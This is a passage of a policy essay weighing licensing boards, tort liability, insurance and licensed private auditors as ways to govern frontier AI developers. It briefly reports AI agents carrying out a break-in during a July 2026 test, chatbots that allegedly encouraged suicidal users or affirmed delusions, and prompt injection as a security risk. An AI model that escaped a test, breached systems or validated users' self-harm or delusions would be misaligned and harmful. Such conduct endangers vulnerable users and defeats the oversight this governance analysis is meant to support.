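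The disciplinary record is less encouraging. Sharma reports that state medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly and that they tolerate some poor care. She also quotes one account in which the public often sees professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". These are judgements rather than case counts, so they don't show how many bad doctors keep their licences. But they weaken the idea that an AI engineer would refuse an order for fear of being disciplined by a licensing board, because a penalty deters little if boards rarely impose it.

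Critics also say that licensing mainly keeps competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit entry and reserve for themselves work that others could do. But she argues that the evidence against licensing in general is too thin to justify abolishing it, and that even its harshest critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge quality.

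Customers cannot judge the safety of a frontier model for themselves, but a licensing board might not be able to judge it any better. A medical board can compare a surgeon's decision with those of many others who have performed the same operation, whereas an AI board might have to assess a training run that was the first of its kind.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. They had no independent professional body to protect them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the investigation of the July break-in.

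OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that the company itself had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting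 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The dismissed researchers set out their case in an open letter on 8 October, which also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists three recipients, all of them OpenAI bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers could publish their account, but they had no professional tribunal to hear it.

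Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI investigated the case itself and did not say in detail what the three researchers had done wrong. A licensing board would have helped. Its code could have stated in advance what an engineer may tell an outside evaluator, and a tribunal could have heard evidence on whether the researchers had kept to it. The tribunal might have ruled against them, since professions also punish members who break confidences. Even a ruling in their favour would not have restored their jobs unless the licensing statute also protected engineers from dismissal.

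### Uncertain science, large firms and AI-written code

Some people object that AI engineering has no settled body of knowledge for a profession to enforce. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that a code can forbid the worst practices while experts argue about the rest. Customary care also allows minority views that responsible experts support.

This answer is good for routine mistakes, such as using weather data from Mumbai to make forecasts for La Paz. It is much weaker for the most important frontier decisions. Experts disagree sharply about whether a powerful new model is safe to release, so if support from any respectable school of thought counts as a defence, a developer could defend almost any release.

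Another objection is that companies, not individual engineers, make these decisions. Sharma replies with the example of the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change and later argued that a colleague was responsible for that part. The disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for the whole structure. A similar rule in AI would make one identifiable person responsible for everything from the training data to the final safety tests.

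The rule would work only if a company needed a licensed engineer's approval to release a model. Otherwise executives, who would need no licence, could release it on their own authority. The Hyatt case also shows the limits of professional discipline, since the committee could act only after people had died.

AI systems now write most of the code at leading developers, which makes it harder to hold a person responsible for a mistake. Claudia Haupt argues in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that the more independently an AI system advises patients and clients, the less sense it makes to discipline its programmers. A seal rule partly avoids the problem because it makes the person who approves the work responsible, whoever or whatever wrote it. But engineers may end up approving far more code than they can read, and punishing them for errors they had no realistic chance of finding would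 do little for safety.

Industry capture of the licensing board may be the hardest problem. A few companies employ most of the people qualified to serve on it, and engineers who judged their colleagues harshly might later need a job at one of those companies. Choi also asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its most prominent leaders believe that self-governance cannot work.

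As safeguards, Sharma proposes lay members, proper funding, open proceedings and antitrust enforcement against boards that restrict entry unfairly. She would also consider giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These measures would make the board harder for developers to control, but also heavily dependent on the federal government, which Sharma considers too slow, too short of expertise and too easily captured to oversee AI on its own.

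## The case for liability law and the courts

Courts already have power over AI developers, whereas a licensing board for AI engineers would need a new statute. Tort law, under which people sue for wrongs other than breach of contract, covers new technologies by default. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who is sceptical of relying on tort law, points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that no American law exempts software from it.

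Supporters of liability point out that a developer knows more about its models than anyone else, because it has run the tests and decided which risks to accept. A legislature would know much less, and detailed rules might be out of date by the next release. If the developer has to pay for the harm its models do, it has a reason to use what it knows to prevent it, and nobody needs to tell it in advance which precautions to take.

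Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants tort law to be central to AI governance. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that liability could substantially reduce the risk from AI, but that American law is inadequate because claimants must prove negligence and can seldom win punitive damages.

Economists have proved that liability leads firms to take the right amount of care under ideal conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these conditions: firms are rational and fully informed, markets have no other failures, and courts work as intended. A firm then adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that frontier AI departs from these conditions in several ways, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. The proof therefore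 shows how liability could work, but it is weak evidence that liability works in this industry.

### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). A claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law compensates.

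To decide whether there was a breach, American judges often refer to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that can choose among three safety programmes for a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The table applies Hand's test to his figures.

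| Safety programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | – | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

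Each step costs much less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that stopped at the advanced programme would be negligent. But suppose removing the last 0.1 per cent of risk would cost another $500 million. That would prevent only $200 million of expected harm, so reasonable care would not require it. If the disaster then happened, the developer would owe nothing under a negligence rule but the full $200 billion under strict liability.

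Nobody will know these percentages in a real case. Under California's standard instruction, jurors ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about costs and risks from whatever evidence they have.

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for certain injuries, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) explains. The claimant must show that the defendant sold a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A defect can be a flaw in one item, a bad design shared by the whole line, or a missing warning. A chatbot's tendency to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves would probably count as a design defect, because every copy has it.

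Some courts judge a product's design by asking whether it was less safe than consumers expect, while others weigh its risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. Under either approach, product liability does not cover models that a developer uses only internally or that are stolen from it. It would probably not have covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test.

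### Where AI makes the proof difficult

Developers owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, not only their customers, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But this duty mainly covers physical injury. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim in negligence because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

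Foreseeability is harder to judge for general-purpose models. A company that makes diagnostic software can list most of the ways it might go wrong, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) raises the concern that courts will instead find almost any harm foreseeable. It argues that because all human action depends on intelligence, it is hard to name any harm that the developer of a human-level AI could not have foreseen.

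Developers' own reports make it easier to show that the gravest dangers were foreseeable. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If such an attack occurred, the company would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it.

Misuse by others raises a further problem, because a developer can foresee a crime without being to blame for it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. It would be odd to hold the developer liable just because the model taught well. Judges already reject some similar claims, such as the claim that car dealers have a duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. But Ramakrishnan also rejects the view of some people in the industry that developers should never be liable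 for misuse. A company that guarded a dangerous model so badly that criminals stole it would be a good candidate for liability.

Causation may be the hardest element to prove. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model later hurt someone, the claimant must still show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps by revealing a fault that the developer would then have fixed. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult.

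Ramakrishnan replies that judges have relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would have defeated a whole class of deserving claimants. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Judges could apply the same reasoning to a skipped safety test, although these precedents do not oblige them to.

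He would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot told a psychotic user that his delusions were true, the jury could infer negligence from that behaviour, without expert evidence about how the company trained the chatbot. Courts already allow such inferences for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness.

### Negligence or strict liability

Weil would rather hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. He argues that the worst failures may come from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. If victims had to prove carelessness, a court might then find that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, and the victims would get no compensation.

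Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can be the careless act. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that pleaded it could not control its model would be admitting that it had released something uncontrollable. This is a good answer where the danger was evident, but a weaker one where the developer reasonably thought the risk was small, as with the last 0.1 per cent in the example above.

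He also argues that strict liability would make developers too cautious, because they pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse, and everyone else would lose useful advice. Weil would correct this by subsidising beneficial AI. But a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to train the model to refuse that question.

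Weil's case is stronger for a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally applied such rules to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He also finds it hard to define which capabilities the rule should cover. Finding flaws in computer code helps both attackers and defenders, and there is no sharp line between finding flaws and carrying out attacks. This is a serious problem for hacking but less of a problem for designing new pathogens, where a legislature could draw a reasonably clear line.

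### The chatbot lawsuits

The leading American case concerns Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company behind it and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the service, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, but not so far as they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

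This was the first ruling on whether product liability applies to such a system. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones. The settlement spared the families a long legal fight, but it means no higher court will review the ruling and other claimants have no verdict to rely on.

OpenAI faces a larger group of suits. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued the company over his suicide, which they say ChatGPT encouraged. They allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that this cut the planned safety evaluation from months to a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

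Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Another suit, filed in December, alleges that ChatGPT supported a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. These are allegations, and the similar claims in the Character.AI cases were settled without being proven.

When Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026, no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. On narrower points, California's legislature has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and has allowed people to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

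The American Law Institute, a private association of lawyers, judges and scholars, may also influence the answer. It has begun a project on civil liability for AI, and The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as one of the scholars leading it. The institute cannot make law, but most states adopted its 1960s rule on defective products within a few years, according to Ball. This is one of the better examples of polycentric governance in American law, since independent courts came to share a rule that no central authority had imposed.

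The chatbot cases are easier to prove than many others would be, because a saved conversation shows what the model told the victim. Someone whose hospital lost power in a cyberattack would have no such record, and might never learn which model the attackers used.

### Europe's answer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product and expressly includes AI systems. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

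A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not show that the company was careless. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This directly addresses the difficulty that Weil sees in American law.

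However, only individuals can claim under the directive. They can do so for harms such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and loss of private property or data. A company that loses millions in an AI-assisted attack must rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025, so those claims remain subject to the differing laws of 27 countries.

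### Disputes that affect people outside the courtroom

Lon Fuller used the word "polycentric" for disputes that affect many people who are not in court, and he doubted that judges could handle them. He compared such disputes to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Suppose a judge ordered a developer to stop its model discussing medicines after one patient died. The order would affect doctors and patients who relied on the model and companies that had built products on it, and the judge might hear from none of them.

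One reply is that ordinary lawsuits also affect people who are not before the court. Aligica and Tarko quote the legal scholar Jeff King, who observes that a finding of negligence can bankrupt a business and damage a large network of other firms. King adds that courts have a responsibility to clarify the law for people who are not parties to the case. If effects on absent people were enough to disqualify judges, judges could decide very little. But Fuller objected to courts deciding cases where these effects are extensive, and an order against a widely used AI model would have unusually extensive ones.

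Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1976 that American judges had already learned to handle cases that affect many groups. In suits over school segregation and prison conditions, they heard from those groups, encouraged the parties to negotiate a plan, and supervised it for years. Before making an order, a judge in an AI case could likewise invite hospitals and rival developers to give their views.

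Judges can also appoint their own experts instead of choosing between those the parties hire. State engineers played a similar role in the Raymond Basin case, but they took years to study an aquifer that changed slowly. Neutral experts on frontier models are scarce, and a model may be obsolete before they finish studying it.

These replies are more convincing when a court decides who should pay for past harm than when it decides whether a developer may release a model next week.

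### What liability might do to developers

Ball fears that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever cases happened to reach them. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Lawyers would also sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller firm that had built on its model was more to blame.

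He thinks the benefits would be modest. Only about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, and too few cases go to trial to provide much guidance. He also notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns to buy insurance.

Ball's main argument against liability for misuse is that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. When a fraudster phones thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. But Ball notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Frontier AI developers are not, so exempting them from misuse claims would remove one of the few outside pressures on them. His objection covers only misuse, and he accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and harms strangers.

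Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law, identifies a deeper problem that undermines the reason for relying on liability. Liability is supposed to make developers use what they know, but it can also give them a reason not to look for dangers. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence that the company knew about it and expose the company to punitive damages. A developer might even prefer to release a model openly, because victims would then find it harder to prove which model had harmed them.

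Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a model can cause harm would still help claimants. He concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make developers investigate dangers before anyone is hurt.

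## The case for insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has agreed to pay a developer's damages has a reason to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt, and it can require inspections as a condition of cover. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. It depends on liability law. By some estimates, insurers already make 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims. If they could also make their customers more careful, liability would put pressure on developers before an accident as well as after it.

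### How an insurer can reduce harm

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers with regulators and courts in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and Trout takes his list of insurers' tools largely from them. Besides attaching conditions and refusing cover, an insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect customers' work, and reject claims from those who broke the terms. Customers also pay a deductible, the first part of each loss. Insurers also pay for safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules, which can make a whole industry safer.

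Insurers have a financial reason to reduce the risks they cover. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it gains from every accident it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

An insurer may also profit from precautions that no single customer would pay for. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner isn't paid for that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick. American car insurers later funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, though it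 is hard to say how much of that was due to insurers.

A study of American drivers found that safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that those who did became 30 per cent safer still. An AI developer's insurer might similarly refuse cover until the developer protected its systems against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads.

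### When cover does more good than harm

Cover also creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer restores more care than moral hazard removes. Trout published a framework in December 2025 for judging when this happens. He starts with the care a company would take if markets and courts worked perfectly. He then subtracts the care lost to existing distortions, such as fierce competition, and to moral hazard, and adds the care the insurer's efforts restore.

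Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million on safety, but competition has led it to spend only $60 million. Once insured, it becomes less careful and spends $50 million. If the insurer's conditions then raise spending to $80 million, insurance has helped. If they raise it only to $55 million, the developer would have spent more without insurance. And if the developer had been spending the full $100 million from the start, the insurer could at best have restored the spending that its own cover had reduced. Trout doesn't estimate these amounts for real developers.

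He argues that the distortions are greatest for rare catastrophes that hurt strangers. Customers can abandon a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, which gives its developer a commercial reason to fix it, but people who lose electricity in an AI-assisted attack may never have been customers. Research on pollution insurance broadly supports him. Cover for small, frequent releases sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

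Trout identifies two reasons why AI developers neglect such catastrophes, besides the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. Safety research costs one company money but also helps its rivals. And a disaster at any developer would damage the reputation of them all, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant damaged the reputation of American nuclear power, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

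He had earlier thought the main problem was that developers would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owed. He changed his mind after concluding that the largest technology companies could absorb a liability of $20 billion, about the most insurance cover any company can buy, although some of the start-ups could not.

How hard insurers work to reduce losses depends, in Trout's account, on four things.

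| Factor | Insurers do more | Insurers do less |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies that keep good records | Many small and varied customers |
| Risk | Very large losses under clear rules of liability | Crime, fast-changing technology, and harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease |
| Insurer | Specialists, and mutuals, which their policyholders own | General insurers, and national funds that charge a flat rate |
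| Market | One dominant insurer, which keeps the benefit of its safety work | Many competitors, which can take advantage of one another's safety work |

Frontier AI fits the first row well because there are few developers. It only partly fits the second row. The possible losses are large enough to hold an insurer's attention, but the technology changes quickly and some of the worst scenarios involve criminals.

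An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer would want each to meet the usual standard, but it would have little reason to fund research that raised the standard and exposed its other customers to claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which would also leave less to dispute in court and so make preventing accidents a better investment than contesting claims. He cites American employers as an example. After the law made them clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, their insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

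### What nuclear insurers achieved

Nuclear power is the most useful precedent, because insurers had to cover it with almost no record of accidents. American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers were not offering it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which clarified who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above that cover. Insurers then pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

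Today the act provides cover in layers. The plant's own policy with the pool pays first. Congress added a second layer in 1975, which every nuclear operator in the country must pay into only after an accident whose damage exceeds that policy. The government phased out its original guarantee as the industry took on more of the risk. The pool's own share has stayed modest, and after inflation its maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

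The insurance pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. The engineers' ratings correlate with the reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually confidential. This correlation suggests the surcharges reflect real differences between plants.

Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor operating for one year). A 1975 government report had put the figure at one in 20,000. When the regulator reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer. Their higher estimate may partly reflect caution rather than insight, because insurers routinely charge more when they are unsure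 of a risk.

Good pricing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose operator had liability insurance from the pool. Afterwards, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's policies, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 per cent and gives insurers much of the credit.

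But the public regulator also deserves much of the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence, and the institute has used that power as a threat. It once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the commission. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that insurers can be effective alongside a powerful regulator, but frontier AI developers in America have no such regulator.

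A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal failings on both sides. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### Why cyber insurers did little for security

Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging precedent, and in some ways a closer one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' efforts over more than two decades did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attack.

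One reason was poor data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, and most kept those other attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims predicted future ones badly. Insurers did not foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Insurers were also bad at telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. Premiums therefore depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might save nothing. Insurers weren't sure which protections worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone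 wrong.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. The victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, and experts agree on little about how to make models safe beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for harms that are easy to see and count, such as crashes by driverless cars.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they generally require multi-factor authentication. He also points out that they make money. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers' losses were only about 32 per cent of their premiums.

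The required protections are a real answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, but the profits are not, because an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst losses while its customers remain as vulnerable as before. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

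### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

The lack of past losses is a bigger problem when insuring against AI catastrophes than against everyday errors. Trout answers that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that an AI model is much cheaper to test to breaking point than a nuclear reactor. But a test only shows what a model can do under test conditions, and an insurer also needs to know how often that behavior will cause damage in the world.

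Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers cope well with dangers they have thought about and badly with the rest. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Before September 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. He therefore wants insurers to rehearse possible AI disasters, so that fewer surprise them.

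He also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based only on how widely a developer deploys its models would still make rapid expansion more expensive and so slow the race between developers. But it would give a careful developer no advantage over a reckless one of the same size, so it could do little to improve either company's safety work.

### Competition on price

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz criticise the idea of insurers as private regulators. According to Trout, they point out that an insurer can spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a competitor that spent nothing and charges a lower premium. They also object to counting deductibles among the insurer's tools, because a deductible is just the uninsured part of a loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change how people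 behave.

Competition can also weaken inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires because they feared more thorough checks would upset clients. A developer looking for cover could likewise choose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions.

Trout largely accepts this criticism, and it is one reason he wants a single specialised insurer for the worst AI risks. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can create such an insurer for AI.

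### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout does not expect the market to create one. Ordinary policies already exclude many catastrophic losses, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. He sees little need for the government to intervene in small accidents that hurt customers, because business customers already demand protection. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how smaller AI companies buy insurance to win contracts with large businesses and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

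He warns against a law requiring many companies to insure against every kind of AI harm, with limits of around $100 million and the usual exclusions. Insurers would spread their attention thinly and wait for losses before working out what to charge. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and would do little to restrain it.

His alternative would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and could not use a captive (an insurer it owns). The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

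Commercial insurers would probably not sell such a policy. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and very little cover to be available much beyond $500 million. Cyber premiums are typically 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit.

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them, pay for shared safety research and borrow engineers from its members. If they failed to organise one, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool like the one for nuclear power. Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would, but thinks the threat of it would help make developers cooperate.

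Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that could benefit from a bigger role for insurance. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. The mutual he recommends would be a non-profit owned by the developers.

That ownership is also the plan's main weakness, since the companies would own the body meant to restrain them. Trout answers that no single member would control the board and that each would want to stop the others from taking reckless risks. This is persuasive where developers' interests conflict, but much less so where they share an interest, such as keeping embarrassing evidence out of court, as the nuclear operators did.

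If insurance were mandatory, refusing cover would be a much stronger sanction, because a developer without insurance would be breaking the law. However, Trout notes that competition law would not let a mutual exclude developers arbitrarily, so the mutual would need safety grounds for refusal that could survive a legal challenge. And if one insurer covered the whole industry, there would be no second insurer to notice its mistakes.

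A post on Oxford's law faculty blog (2025) proposes a more indirect route to a mutual insurer. If the law made developers share financial responsibility for one another's catastrophes, they would have a reason to monitor their rivals and might insure themselves jointly, as many of the largest American law firms do. The nuclear industry's history gives some reason to doubt this, because operators have shared losses in much this way since 1975 but did not form an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident.

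### Other forms of compulsory cover

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, first published in the magazine AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law & AI, also argues for compulsory insurance. It compares insurers with independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify developers under a government licence. Under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay their certifier, giving the certifier a financial reason to be lenient. An insurer that underestimates the danger, by contrast, has to pay for the damage itself.

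Insurers have their own money at risk, which is a real advantage, but developers would normally choose and pay them, just as they would certifiers. The insurer's stake is a weak safeguard if a disaster is so unlikely in any one year that a lenient insurer can expect to collect premiums for a long time before paying a claim. Insurers may also need certifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification could provide one.

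Compulsory insurance could also come from the state. Trout (2024) proposed a government disaster scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk and rising with the computing power used. The fee would charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. But governments have a poor record of charging according to risk, and Trout later acknowledged that the American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge roughly flat rates.

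AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up collateral in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but they could lose the collateral if a defined disaster occurred. The money would therefore already be available when victims needed it. Investors would have less control than an insurer over a developer's daily work, so they would influence the developer mainly through the price they charged.

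### Whether insurers would crowd out public rules

Legislators might leave AI safety to insurers and never build the expertise to regulate it themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think something like this happened with cyberattacks. In their view, the government could have started requiring companies to report attacks twenty years earlier than it did, but regulators assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would gather the information.

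Trout accepts that the concern is reasonable but replies that private and public rules can strengthen each other. Car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, and the threat of tougher regulation helped keep the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body strict. He and his critics agree that governments should make developers disclose more, and both support California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

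His own plan would first need a good deal of public regulation. Legislators would have to decide which catastrophes to name, how much cover to require and who should be liable, and officials would have to check that developers had bought the cover.

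## The case for licensed private auditors

A legislature could set the results that AI developers must achieve and license private firms to work out how. Gillian Hadfield calls this a regulatory market in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Hadfield teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University and developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

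### How a regulatory market would work

The government first sets a required outcome. One of Hadfield's examples is that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do. Licensed private regulators turn the outcome into tests and working practices, which they apply to their client developers. Every developer must hire a regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. A developer that satisfies its regulator has satisfied the government, and one that doesn't hire a regulator faces penalties.

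Officials then supervise the private regulators. They demand data and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose methods fail to achieve the outcome. Because several firms hold licences, the government can close one without leaving the industry unsupervised.

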